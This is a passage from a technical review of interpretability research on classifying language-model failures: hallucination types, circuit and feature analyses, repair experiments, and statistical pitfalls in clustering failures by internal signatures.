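The two types of error come from a cutoff on a continuous rank, not from clustering. In Llama-2, an answer whose best rank is 320 counts as retrieved and one at 321 doesn't. The vast majority of correctly answered queries pass the cutoff and many of the errors don't, so it isn't arbitrary. But the same pattern would appear if the errors ranged smoothly from complete retrieval failures to near misses.

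Yu and colleagues therefore tested whether different components cause the errors in each group. They added random noise to the subject's tokens, kept the cases where the noise made the model favor the right answer, and patched single activations between the noisy and original runs. The paper is inconsistent about which run receives the patch. The activations with large effects came mostly from MLP blocks in the lower layers when retrieval failed, and mostly from attention in the upper layers when selection failed.

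This is better evidence than the ranks, because it comes from an intervention and because different parts of the model matter in the two groups. It shows that errors can arise in at least two places, but the results are averages over each group, so they don't show that each error arises in only one. If the effect of the early MLP blocks rose steadily from 0 to 10 as the right answer's rank got worse, splitting the errors in half by rank would give averages of 2.5 and 7.5, which look like two types even though there is no boundary. Plotting the effect for each error against its rank would show whether there is a jump near the cutoff.

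Yu and colleagues also compared the groups on features that the cutoff doesn't use:

- **Association strength.** They measured how closely the subject's input embedding matches those of the right and wrong answers. For failed selection, the averages were 1.17 for the right answer and 1.69 for the wrong one. For failed retrieval, they were 0.47 and 0.81.
- **Robustness.** Noise on the subject's tokens failed to make the model prefer the right answer 86% of the time after failed retrieval, but only 45% of the time after failed selection.
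- **Uncertainty.** The text says the model is less certain when retrieval fails. The reported entropies point the other way, at 4.54 for failed retrieval and 4.76 for failed selection, where higher means less certain.

The difference in robustness is large and fits the theory, because a model that has already retrieved the right answer should need a smaller change to choose it. But it would also fit a continuum, because answers that already rank higher should be easier to move to first place. The uncertainty result supports neither the paper's text nor a clear division.

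A repair that worked on only one group would help settle the question. Yu and colleagues developed a two-stage repair that trains the MLP blocks to promote the right answer and the attention heads to favor it over the wrong one. On paraphrased questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, it raised Llama-2's accuracy to 47.6%, compared with 41.8% for ordinary fine-tuning. But they trained both stages on all the errors together. Training only the MLP blocks on each group, and then only the attention heads, would have tested whether the groups need different repairs.

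### Errors that resemble correct recall

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, divide factual errors by how much the model relied on the subject of the prompt. In one of their examples, a model might complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" because it has often seen the two names together. They call this an associated hallucination. If a model knows nothing about an obscure person and guesses "Portland", the hallucination is unassociated.

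To classify an error, they block attention from the subject's tokens and measure how much the model's predictions change. The error counts as "associated" if the predictions change more than they do for the average correct answer. This cutoff is also a choice, and it is strict, because probably about half of the correct answers would fall below it too. Some "unassociated" errors may therefore rely on the subject nearly as much as a typical correct answer does.

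Cheang's categories don't match Yu's. If the model never retrieved "Honolulu" but had a strong association with "Chicago", the error would count as a retrieval failure under Yu's rule but as associated under Cheang's. Only 16% of LLaMA-3-8B's errors were associated, whereas Yu's rule attributed 78% of Llama-2's errors to failed selection. The models and questions differ, but two schemes for separating the same pair of mechanisms should probably agree more closely.

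Cheang and colleagues found that associated errors look much like correct answers inside the model. Corrupting the activations at the subject's tokens or at the last token strongly changed the predictions for both associated errors and correct answers, but had much less effect on unassociated errors. These tests are informative because the errors had been labeled by a different method, blocking attention. In a plot of last-token activations at layer 25, the unassociated errors formed a distinct cluster, while the associated errors overlapped with correct answers.

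That cluster may not have a single cause. Cheang and colleagues explain that in unassociated errors, little information about the subject reaches the last token, so the activations there mostly reflect the wording of the prompt template. The errors would then lie close together because they lack this information, which could happen for several reasons. For example, the model might never have learned about the subject, or it might have failed to recognize the name.

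The overlap makes associated errors harder to detect and prevent. A probe on LLaMA's last-token activations distinguished unassociated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.93, but associated errors with an AUROC of only 0.69. Cheang and colleagues also trained the model to refuse when it would otherwise hallucinate. After training on unassociated errors, it refused 82% of new unassociated cases, 28% of associated ones and 29.5% of the questions it used to answer correctly. After training on associated errors, it refused only 33% of new associated cases.

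So the groups respond differently to a repair, which Yu and colleagues did not establish. But the repair affects associated errors almost exactly as it affects correct answers, so a similar response doesn't imply a shared fault. A model can recall an association by its normal mechanism and still be wrong because the association doesn't answer the question.

### Knowing a fact and still getting it wrong

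A model can fail to retrieve a fact it has encoded. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested this on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia without examining the models' internal activity. They count a fact as encoded if the model can supply it when given the original passage up to that point. They count it as known if the model can also answer four questions about it. Two of these reverse the direction, such as asking which band first played at a certain club instead of where the band first played.

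GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both from 2025, encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but couldn't recall 25% to 33% of them without reasoning first. Across the models tested, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were encoded but couldn't be recalled directly. On Yu's test, a fact that a model recalls only in the context of its original passage might well look like one it never learned, though more training data would be the wrong fix.

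Other behavioral studies find that models make many errors despite having the relevant knowledge. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) asks models to choose between two candidates, and separately tests whether they know the fact that rules out the wrong one and the fact that fits the right one. With one Claude setting, the model had answered both separate tests correctly in 60.66% of the errors. Not knowing either fact explained at most 5.50% of errors. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) calls such errors semantic illusions, after people's tendency to answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know it was Noah.

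These studies support a distinction between lacking a fact and failing to use it, but they don't show where the failure occurs. *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (2024) found that simple classifiers could use activations to separate ignorance, error despite knowledge and correct answers moderately well. *HACK* (2025) found that errors despite knowledge fall on different questions in different models, and even in the same model under different prompts. It still infers that the underlying mechanisms are similar, because results transfer between the prompts. A different list of failing questions is therefore not evidence of a different mechanism.

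### Different signatures on different datasets

In *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared errors on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, with errors on NQ-Open, whose questions are plainly factual. They clustered Gemma 2 2B sparse autoencoder features that respond to similar texts into 270 groups, called parcels after the regions on a brain map. A language model named each parcel from the texts that activated it most. The researchers then compared parcel activity between true and false answers.

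On TruthfulQA, parcels for checking facts were more active in true answers, while parcels for retrieving information were more active in false ones. Sun and colleagues conclude that the model retrieved misleading associations without evaluating them. On NQ-Open, true answers had more activity in several retrieval parcels and stronger coordination between some of them, so the researchers describe the errors as a breakdown in coordination. The Country Identification parcel was 39.3 units more active in false answers on TruthfulQA but 39.7 units more active in true answers on NQ-Open.

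Sun and colleagues clustered features but grouped errors only by dataset, so a difference between the two groups could come from the questions. They also measured activity over the tokens of the answer, so the results are sensitive to the answers' content. A true answer to a trick question often contains a denial, which alone could activate a fact-checking parcel. Country Identification might reverse because false answers name more countries in one dataset and true answers do in the other.

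Some of the statistical evidence is also weaker than it looks. The difference for the main fact-checking parcel has a p-value of 0.0068. If that value is uncorrected, about two of the 270 parcels would show a difference this strong by chance. One of the reported connections has a p-value of 0.0087. By the same reasoning, more than 300 of the roughly 36,000 possible pairs of parcels would match it by chance. Other differences are far too large to be chance, including one for a parcel that retrieves facts about celebrities (p = 1.9 × 10⁻⁹).

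Sun and colleagues used the signatures to detect hallucinations, with an average AUROC of 0.681 on Gemma 2 2B and 0.840 on a 9-billion-parameter version. Strengthening some parcels and suppressing others also made answers more accurate on both datasets and on a set of medical questions, which is evidence that the parcels affect accuracy. Applying the adjustments derived from TruthfulQA to NQ-Open, and vice versa, would test whether there are two mechanisms. If there are, each set of adjustments should improve accuracy on its own dataset but have little effect on the other, or even reduce accuracy there.

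### Fingerprints of a reasoning step

When a model writes out its reasoning, an investigator can look for the step that went wrong. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, do this with a method called Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV). It has four stages:

1. Replace each MLP block of Llama 3.1 8B with a transcoder, so that the model computes with sparse features.
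2. For each reasoning step, build an attribution graph, which traces influence from the input tokens through the active features to the output.
3. Summarize the graph in a fixed list of statistics, such as the number of active features in each layer, their average influence and the density of connections.
4. Train a classifier to predict from these statistics whether the step is correct.

Zhao and colleagues tested CRV on logical expressions, on arithmetic and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They compared it with methods that use the model's output probabilities or its activations. The table gives AUROC as a percentage:

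| Training data | Logic | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logic | 75.87 | 69.59 | 44.37 |
| Arithmetic | 61.58 | 92.47 | 57.04 |
| GSM8K | 45.77 | 55.11 | 70.17 |
| All three | 65.18 | 90.51 | 70.62 |
| Best other method | 58.81 | 76.45 | 62.55 |

CRV beat the other methods on every task when trained on that task, but it raises too many false alarms to be a practical detector. To catch 95% of the errors, it would have to flag 37% of the correct steps in arithmetic and 80% of those in GSM8K. Zhao and colleagues say it also takes too much computation for routine use and present it as a research tool.

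They conclude from the poor transfer that errors in different tasks have different internal patterns. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) similarly reports that different neurons predict factual hallucinations in different domains. But a classifier can fail to transfer even if errors have the same effect in every task. Suppose correct steps have 100 active features in arithmetic and 200 in word problems, and an error adds 20 in both. A classifier that learned to flag anything above 110 in arithmetic would flag every word problem, so its AUROC on word problems would be 50, no better than chance. Measuring each statistic relative to its average for the task would test this explanation.

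The classifier distinguishes correct steps from incorrect ones but doesn't identify the causes of the errors. Clustering the statistics of the incorrect steps may not separate those causes either. In a two-dimensional plot, the incorrect steps form a dense region inside the cloud of correct ones, with no obvious subgroups. The statistics also omit which features were active, so a step where the model multiplies too early could have the same number of features, with the same average influence, as one where it adds too early. Similarly, in the date example, a misread date and a bad subtraction could have the same fingerprint.

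The graphs themselves keep this information, and Zhao and colleagues used it to repair individual errors. For 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model correctly added 5 and 9 but then multiplied 7 by 14, and eventually answered 105. CRV flagged the multiplication, and the graph contained a very active feature in the last layer that responds to multiplication. When the researchers set that feature to zero and reran the step, the model added 14 and 7 and reached the right answer, 147. They repaired another error by strengthening a feature that was too weak.

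These repairs are good evidence that the features affected the two errors. But a multiplication feature in the last layer may only carry out an operation selected in earlier layers, and switching it off might block multiplication even where the model should multiply. Two cases also can't show how common either fault is. Switching off the same feature for every arithmetic error would at least identify those with the same fault.

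### A feature that predicts failure without causing it

A strong predictor of failure may have no causal role. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) tested GPT-2 small on 300 indirect object identification (IOI) prompts, in which the model must name the person who receives an object. They compared 24,576 sparse autoencoder features at layer 8 between the 61 prompts the model failed and those it got right.

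The feature that differed most between failures and successes averaged 10.28 on failures and 0.18 on successes. Its published label concerned cryptographic keys, and it was active because 45 of the prompts were about giving someone "the keys". GPT-2 failed on 42 of these (93.3%) and on 19 of the other 255 (7.5%). An obvious explanation is that the model confused house keys with encryption keys, which disrupted its choice of name.

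Moghadasi and Ghaderi tested the explanation in three ways. Removing the feature from the 45 prompts didn't improve accuracy, which fell from three correct answers (6.7%) to two (4.4%). A classifier using the raw activations predicted failure as well as one using the 100 best features, with AUROCs of 0.929 and 0.927. When they generated new prompts with other random seeds, "the keys" still caused failures at least 75% of the time, but a different feature had the largest difference in each of the four other runs.

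The failed ablation doesn't completely rule out the feature as a cause. Nine other features differed almost as much between failures and successes, and if they also respond to "keys", they could still cause the error after one is removed. The error may also have started before layer 8. Patching in activations from a matching prompt about a book, one layer at a time, would help locate where it started.

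It would also help to look at what the model wrote. The scoring counted any first word other than the right name as a failure, and GPT-2 may have continued with "the", because "the keys to the" is a very common phrase. If so, most of these failures weren't confusions between two people, and explaining them doesn't require a hidden confusion about cryptography.

Clustering the 61 failures by their features would very probably group the 42 with "the keys" in the prompt. Because the objects in the prompts were chosen at random, that group would reflect a real cause in the input, even though the feature that defines it isn't the internal cause. The other 19 failures remain unexplained. Without the "keys" prompts, only 5 features differed significantly between failures and successes, down from 146.

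### Sound mechanisms that lose the vote

Sorting errors by where the computation broke assumes that it broke in a particular place. In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) describe errors in which the right mechanism works but other components outweigh it. They studied seven models with up to 7 billion parameters on closing brackets in a line of code. After `print(str(str(str(450`, for example, the correct continuation is four closing brackets, which the model can write as a single token.

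All the models got the easy cases with one or two brackets right, but the GPT-2 models always got the four-bracket cases wrong. Rai and colleagues applied the logit lens to individual attention heads and MLP neurons to see how many brackets each one favored. They call a component's mechanism sound if it favors the right number at least 70% of the time for two or more of the four bracket counts, and faulty otherwise. In CodeLlama-7b, only 7 of the 1,024 heads had a sound mechanism. One of them was right almost 100% of the time on all four counts, while the full model averaged 96%.

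Each component adds its contribution to the final scores, so many weak contributions can outweigh a strong one. Suppose one reliable head adds 4 points to the right token, and six unreliable heads each add 1 point to a wrong one. The wrong token wins 6 to 4. Multiplying the reliable head's output by 1.6 raises the right token to 6.4, and the model answers correctly. Rai and colleagues repair models this way, multiplying the outputs of the most reliable heads by a factor between 1.1 and 2. Strengthening ten heads in GPT-2 XL raised its accuracy on three and four brackets from 0% to about 100%.

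This shows that the model already had components that could produce the right answer. It is weaker evidence about what caused the errors, because the researchers strengthened reliable heads rather than switching off faulty ones. By their own definition, GPT-2 XL has only four sound heads, so at least six of the ten they strengthened were "faulty", though many of those may still be good at one bracket count. A successful repair also doesn't identify a unique fault, since in Pythia-6.9b, strengthening either of two non-overlapping sets of four heads raised accuracy to about 100%.

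If errors occur when the contributions of many components add up to a higher score for the wrong answer, grouping prompts by one broken stage could be misleading. It might be better to list, for each failure, how much each component raised or lowered the wrong answer's score relative to the right one's. The investigator could cluster the failures by these lists, then switch off the components that contributed most to the errors in one cluster and check whether this corrects those errors but not the ones in other clusters. As with the rules of thumb for addition in *ADAG*, the same component might contribute to errors in several clusters.

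How a model responds when its sound mechanisms are strengthened could help sort its errors. Strengthening them raised Pythia-6.9b's accuracy on multiplication from 14.4% to 34.7%, so faulty mechanisms may have outweighed sound ones in many of those errors. GPT-2 XL's accuracy on addition stayed at 0%. It may have had no sound mechanism for addition to strengthen, though the failed repair doesn't prove this. GPT-2 Small also failed to improve on four brackets, and Rai and colleagues couldn't find the reason, since it had as many accurate heads for that task as GPT-2 Medium, where the repair worked.

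## When clusters mislead and how to test them

### Topic outweighs mechanism

Failures differ in topic as well as in cause, and the difference in topic is often larger. In a variant of the date example, half the failing questions are about invoices and half are about train tickets. For each topic, the model misreads the dates in half the questions and subtracts incorrectly in the rest. Suppose each signature consists of two numbers, x for the topic and y for the cause. The failures then form four groups of equal size at (0, 0), (0, 1), (4, 0) and (4, 1).

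K-means with two clusters searches for the split with the smallest squared distances between points and their cluster centers. A split by topic has centers at (0, 0.5) and (4, 0.5), with a squared distance of 0.25 per point. A split by mechanism has centers at (2, 0) and (2, 1), with a squared distance of 4 per point. K-means therefore sorts the failures by topic, and each cluster contains both mechanisms in equal parts. The silhouette score is also higher for the split by topic, at about 0.88 compared with 0.22 for the split by mechanism. Using four clusters would keep the mechanisms apart but split each one in two, and an investigator might conclude that there were four causes.

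One remedy is to subtract each topic's mean from its signatures. The groups then lie at (0, −0.5) and (0, 0.5), whatever their topic, and k-means separates the mechanisms. Ball and colleagues similarly subtracted the plain request's activation from that of its jailbroken version.

Subtracting each topic's mean fails if topic and mechanism go together. If the model misreads dates only on invoices and subtracts badly only on tickets, the groups lie at (0, 0) and (4, 1), and removing the topic means moves both to (0, 0). Even a partial link can be enough to make the method fail. Suppose there are 50 failures on each topic, with 45 misreadings and 5 bad subtractions on invoices and the reverse on tickets. After the topic means are removed, the misreadings have y values of −0.1 and −0.9, and the bad subtractions have 0.9 and 0.1. Splitting the failures by mechanism leaves a total squared distance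 of 5.8 from the cluster centers. Separating the five failures at one end from the other 95 leaves only 4.7, and k-means minimizes this total, so it favors that split over the correct one.

The investigator can separate the topic from the error by rewriting each failing question on the other topic, with the same dates, and recomputing its signature. If a question changes clusters when the invoice becomes a ticket, but the model makes the same error, the clusters follow the topic.

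Some methods are designed to group inputs with similar content. *Efficient Failure Pattern Identification of Predictive Algorithms* (2023) links two inputs when each is among the other's nearest neighbors in a classifier's activations, and builds failure patterns from the connected sets. It assumes that inputs with nearby activations are similar in meaning. One of its patterns contains pictures of blonde-haired girls with tanned skin, but the classifier could be failing on those pictures for two different reasons, or failing on pictures of other people for the same reason.

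### The number of groups, the layer and the distance

An investigator also has to choose a layer, a number of clusters and a measure of distance. For example, three failures might have the signatures (1, 0), (10, 0) and (9, 3). By Euclidean distance, the last two are the closest pair, at 3.2 apart. By cosine similarity, which compares directions and ignores length, the first two match perfectly, with a similarity of 1.0, compared with 0.95 for the last two. Neither measure is right in general, but cosine similarity is probably better if a feature does the same job whether it is weakly or strongly active.

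The best measure also depends on the signature. *Outlier-Robust Group Inference via Gradient Space Clustering* (2022) argues that gradients separate hidden groups within a class better than activations do, and illustrates this with logistic regression, where an example's gradient is its input multiplied by the model's error on it. An input of (2, 1) with an error of 0.05 gives (0.1, 0.05), while an input of (2, −1) with an error of 0.9 gives (1.8, −0.9). Gradients are therefore close to zero for examples the model handles well and larger for those it handles badly. The average gradient also leans toward examples with a high loss, which tend to come from minority groups, so the method measures cosine distance from that average. Much of this advantage would disappear in a set of only failures, because the model's error is large on all of them.

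Rai and colleagues chose their clustering settings by grid search, using the silhouette score and the gap statistic, but they don't settle whether settings chosen this way recover meaningful mechanisms. The search also inflates the winning score, because the best of, say, 50 settings will score well even on data without groups. Any comparison with shuffled data therefore has to repeat the whole search on the shuffled data.

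To test stability, an investigator can cluster many random subsamples of the failures and check whether the same ones stay together. The Rand index is the share of pairs that are together in both clusterings or apart in both. Suppose one run gives {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}, and another gives {1, 2, 4} and {3, 5, 6}. Of the 15 pairs, 2 are together in both runs and 5 are apart in both, so the index is 7/15, or 0.47. The adjusted Rand index corrects for agreement expected by chance. Each run puts 6 pairs together, and chance alone would put 2.4 pairs together in both on average, so the adjusted index is (2 − 2.4)/(6 − 2.4), or −0.11. A value of 1 means identical clusterings, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

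Unstable clusters are a good reason to stop, but stability doesn't guarantee that clusters reflect separate causes. The split between invoices and tickets, for example, would reappear in nearly every subsample.

Shuffling tests whether there are any groups. The investigator shuffles each measurement across the failures, which breaks the links between measurements, and clusters again. Saban kept the original cluster labels instead of reclustering, because 1,000 full reruns would have used most of the experiment's computing budget. Even 99 full reruns would have been more informative. If none of them reached the real score, the p-value would be 1/100. Groups that reflect only topic also pass this test, because the shuffle destroys them too. A stricter test shuffles only among failures on the same topic. This keeps the topic groups intact, so the real data can score higher than the shuffled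 data only if there is further structure within topics.

A network with random weights is another useful control. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) collects reports of attributions, probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses giving plausible explanations of networks that had never been trained. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. An analysis that was standard at the time found "brain activity" that predicted the emotions in the pictures because it didn't correct for multiple comparisons. The paper recommends testing each finding against an explicit alternative.

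Clusters may come from the inputs alone. One test is to cluster an untrained network's activations on the same inputs. An untrained network still gives similar activations to similar texts, so it would probably separate invoices from tickets, but it can't have learned two ways of getting dates wrong. If its clusters match the trained model's, they provide very little evidence about what the trained model learned.

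### Cutting a continuum

K-means divides a smooth range just as it divides separate groups. If eight signatures lie at the whole numbers from 1 to 8, the best split into two clusters is {1, 2, 3, 4} and {5, 6, 7, 8}. This split has a silhouette score of 0.54, even though the signatures are evenly spaced.

Rai and colleagues' entity-binding prompts, which ask what is in one of several listed boxes, may be a real case of clusters dividing a continuous range. On Qwen2.5-7B, circuits for neighboring positions in the list had a Jaccard similarity of 0.60 to 0.76. The similarity fell steadily with distance, reaching 0.41 for the first and eighth positions, and circuits for positions farther apart also transferred less well. When Rai and colleagues clustered prompts for pairs of positions whose circuits didn't transfer, most of the prompts for the eighth position fell into a cluster dominated by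 that position. Prompts for the third and fourth were spread over several clusters, as expected if those positions lay partway along a range.

Signatures can change gradually even when there is more than one mechanism. According to Rai and colleagues, earlier work by Gur-Arieh and colleagues found three interacting mechanisms for entity binding. If one mechanism contributed 90% for the first position and 10% for the last, and a second mechanism contributed the rest, the signatures would also change gradually.

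Interventions could distinguish these possibilities. The investigator would disable one candidate mechanism and plot the loss of accuracy against position, then do the same for the other:

- If the loss jumps at some position, there is a real boundary.
- If one loss falls steadily while the other rises, the model is mixing two mechanisms, and each prompt should get a share of both instead of a label.
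- If both losses rise or fall together, the two candidates are probably parts of one mechanism.

### Many circuits for one task

Clustering by circuits assumes that each prompt has one circuit. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) shows that GPT-2 has many for the same task. Chen and colleagues looked for small sets of edges that can perform indirect object identification (IOI) with every other edge set to zero. After finding one set, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges. The first set had 1,158 edges and the second had 1,289, and each chose the right name on every prompt. They shared only 96 edges, a Jaccard similarity of 4.1%, which the paper describes as close to chance. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46 of the model's roughly 32,500 edges, so the actual overlap is about twice that, though still very small.

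The penalty pushes the sets apart, but they also differ without it. In 20 searches that differed only in their random starting point, the sets shared 20 of the 6,560 edges that appeared in at least one. This figure exaggerates the disagreement, because an edge has to appear in all 20 sets to count. If every search kept each edge of a true core with 80% probability, only about 1% of the core would appear in all 20 sets, yet any two sets would still have a Jaccard similarity of 0.67. Similarity between pairs of searches is a better guide to how noisy a signature is.

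Small changes can also affect the other common methods. Circuits from edge attribution patching (EAP) changed when Chen and colleagues replaced only the names in the prompts. Circuits from ACDC, which removes edges one at a time, changed with the order in which it visited the attention heads in a layer. With edge pruning, repeatability depended on the target. The lowest similarity between two runs on IOI was 0.06 when the circuit only had to favor the right answer, and 0.34 when it had to match the model's predictions for the whole vocabulary. The stricter target gives a more repeatable signature, though Chen and colleagues suspect that the extra agreement comes from edges that serve general output rather than the task.

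They also found three edges that form a chain from the input to the output and by themselves produce the right name 86.7% of the time. Removing any one of them from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two lowered it to about 31%. It isn't clear why the second cut lowers accuracy so much, since one cut already breaks the chain. A clustering signature based on removing edges one at a time would miss all three, because each would score near zero.

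Removing all three edges from the circuits found earlier lowered those circuits' average accuracy on IOI to 52.3%, and new searches that excluded the edges found no circuit with accuracy above 80% for IOI as a whole. Chen and colleagues succeeded when they ran such searches separately on prompts where the recipient's name comes first and prompts where it comes second. Whether a set of edges looks essential therefore depends on how the prompts are already grouped, so using those edges to decide the groups is risky.

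Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether different circuits mean different computations. In their copying task, the model sees five words, followed by a target word and ten distracting words. It then sees the first five words again and must produce the target. The researchers sampled all the words in a prompt from one of four frequency bands, from fairly rare to very common, and added a control condition that followed natural word frequencies. They extracted three circuits for each condition in each of five models.

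The circuits looked specialized, and those for rarer words were larger, but edges found only with rare words also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In the four larger models, the edges that most bands shared were enough to achieve at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal representations between bands also worked. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this phantom specialization, and clustering by edges would produce a false split. Their test could miss accuracy differences smaller than about 0.013 to 0.026, and it doesn't cover differences between token positions or between features inside a component.

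A transfer test can make two separate mechanisms look like one if it keeps every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit, including connections that the search rejected. Many studies keep them all, and in Bayat Makou's experiments this raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. With so many extra connections, almost any circuit would seem to work on almost any group.

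Coarse signatures create the same risk. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared circuits for six tasks. When they described circuits by components and found them with EAP-IG, the circuits for any two tasks on the Gemma-2 models had a Jaccard similarity of at least 0.62. The circuits for Boolean logic and IOI were identical, although the tasks have little in common. When they described circuits by individual neurons, the similarity was never above 0.12. Clustering by components would therefore merge these tasks, and clustering by neurons might well split a single task into several clusters.

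The part shared by several signatures may be more useful than any one signature. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) traced the features behind a model's internal recognition of concepts such as toxicity. The graphs differed between prompts but shared a core of features that appeared early and persisted through the later layers. Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest extracting each circuit several times and keeping the edges that appear in most runs. An investigator could build signatures this way, then use transfer between the resulting groups to decide which to merge.

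### Large changes that don't matter

The layer where failing runs differ most from successful ones may be a poor place to take the signature from, because a large internal change can have no effect on the answer. Suppose a typo changes one internal number by 10 and another by 0.5, and the later layers multiply the first by 0 and the second by 4. The effects on the output are then 0 and 2. Clustering the raw changes would mostly sort failures by the first number, which doesn't affect the output.

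Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, found this kind of conflict between layers. They added typos, scanning errors and four other kinds of noise to questions that language models had answered correctly. For each layer, they measured how far the noise moved the activations and how many of the resulting failures patching in the clean activation corrected. On Phi-3.5 and Llama-3-8B, the two measures had rank correlations between −0.72 and −0.88, so patching tended to work best where the noise moved the activations least.

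In Llama, the clearer case, the difference between clean and noisy runs grew with depth, but patching worked best at layer 1 and did better than the baseline only through layer 8. An early patch has an advantage because all the later layers then work from the clean value. The Phi result is harder to understand. Labiosa and colleagues report that noise in Phi has a large effect in the early layers and then fades, yet patching worked best in the early layers there too.

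The correlations are also uncertain, because neighboring layers are so similar that each correlation rests on the equivalent of only three to five independent layers. Three of the five main models failed a basic check, since patching every layer at once corrected fewer than 80% of their failures. One of them, Gemma-2 9B, had a positive correlation of 0.39. The study is therefore good evidence that the two measures can disagree, but not that they usually do.

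Labiosa and colleagues then tried to repair the models by training adapters, small sets of added weights, in a few neighboring layers at a time. On Llama, an adapter in layers 5 to 9 lowered accuracy on noisy questions by 6.4 percentage points, and one in the deepest layers raised it by 1.1. On Phi, patching had worked best in the early layers, but adapters there lowered accuracy by about 1 point. Adapters in the middle layers lowered it more, and those in the deepest layers made almost no difference.

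Their explanation is convincing. A patch supplies the exact clean value for one input, while an adapter applies a learned change on every input. A change in an early layer also affects everything after it. They confirmed that adapters disturbed the model's activations on clean questions too, and that the earliest adapters disturbed them most in total. So a repair can fail even in the right place, and its failure doesn't show that the investigator misidentified the cause.

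### The repair table

If two groups of failures have different causes, each should respond to its own correction and not to the other's. The investigator needs two corrections and tries both on each group. In the date example, one correction is to spell out the months, and the other is to state the number of days in each month. The results might look like this:

| Group | Fixed by spelling out the months | Fixed by stating the month lengths |
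| --- | --- | --- |
| 60 misread dates | 95% | 5% |
| 40 bad subtractions | 5% | 85% |

Other patterns would reveal a bad grouping. If someone had divided the 100 failures at random, both rows would show about 59% and 37%. If both groups were misread dates, one with slashes and the other with hyphens, both rows would show 95% and 5%. If one correction fixed both groups, as jailbreak vectors did across types of jailbreak, it might act on a later step that both mechanisms share.

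The corrections have to be specific, since telling the model the answer would fix both groups. The investigator should also develop each correction on some of the failures, test it on others, and check that it doesn't make previously correct answers wrong.

Palit and colleagues ran an experiment with the same structure, but they compared two outcomes on the same prompts instead of two groups of failures. For each prompt, they traced one graph of the features behind a probe's toxicity score and another of the features behind the model's next token. On Gemma-2 2B, switching off the features found only in the toxicity graph lowered the toxicity score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the token. Switching off the features found only in the token graph left the score at 101.8 and changed the token every time. Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation. It is stronger evidence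 than a single effect because it can't be produced just by one intervention doing more overall damage than the other.

The separation was weaker for truthfulness. On Gemma, switching off the probe's own features lowered the score from 41.9 to 29.8 but also changed the token in 25% of cases. On Llama-3.2-1B, switching them off barely affected the score.

Scoring errors can make a repair seem to work when it doesn't. Labiosa and colleagues once believed that a training method had improved Phi's accuracy by 7.3 points. But they had limited answers to 100 tokens and scored unfinished ones as empty, so a method that shortened answers looked better. With a limit of 512 tokens, the same adapter lowered accuracy by 3.5 points. In a repair table, this mistake could make a correction look effective on whichever group had the longest answers.

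A repair table needs only two working corrections, not a full explanation of either mechanism. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult to obtain. Anthropic's interpretability team has therefore shifted toward work that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months, including finding the root causes of unwanted behavior. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) describes a similar shift by Google DeepMind's team away from ambitious reverse-engineering.

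### Failure types that share a repair

Researchers can also define a failure type as a group of failures that the same repair fixes. Henn, Sakamoto and colleagues cluster failures by their gradients in *Gradient Clustering for Subtyping of Prediction Failures* (NeurIPS workshop, 2021). They then fine-tune the model on failures of one type and check whether this repairs new failures of that type but not of the others. A longer version, *A Principled Approach to Failure Analysis and Model Repairment* (2021), gives the details.

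The gradient for a failure shows how changing each of the model's weights would reduce the error on it. Henn and colleagues compress the gradients to 10 numbers, run k-means with 3 to 10 clusters and keep the clustering with the highest silhouette score. For each cluster, they then fine-tune a copy of the model on half failures and half previously correct cases, stopping if accuracy on the correct cases falls below 90%. Without that condition, a model could correct a set of missed cancers by labelling every image as cancer.

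Fine-tuning the model on one type of failure gives two scores. Learnability is the fine-tuned model's accuracy on new failures of that type. Independence is the average amount by which that accuracy exceeds the model's accuracy on each of the other types. If fine-tuning on type 1 gives an accuracy of 0.9 on type 1, 0.3 on type 2 and 0.1 on type 3, the learnability is 0.9 and the independence is the average of 0.6 and 0.8, or 0.7.

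They tested this on a network that classifies patches of bowel tissue as benign or malignant and on one that finds catheters in ultrasound images of pigs' hearts:

| Grouping | Tissue: learnability | Tissue: independence | Catheters: learnability | Catheters: independence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.01 |
| False positives and false negatives | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.14 |
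| Human labels (tissue type or image type) | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| Clusters of activations | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| Clusters of gradients | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.48 |

The random groups confirm that the independence score detects mixed types. Gradients did better than activations on independence in both tasks, but on catheters they beat the clinicians' image types by only 0.02, with a spread of about 0.17 between types. On tissue, two of the gradient clusters contained the same kind of malignant tissue, but one had darker images with less texture. Fine-tuning on one only partly fixed the other, so sorting by tissue type would have merged two failure types that needed somewhat different repairs.

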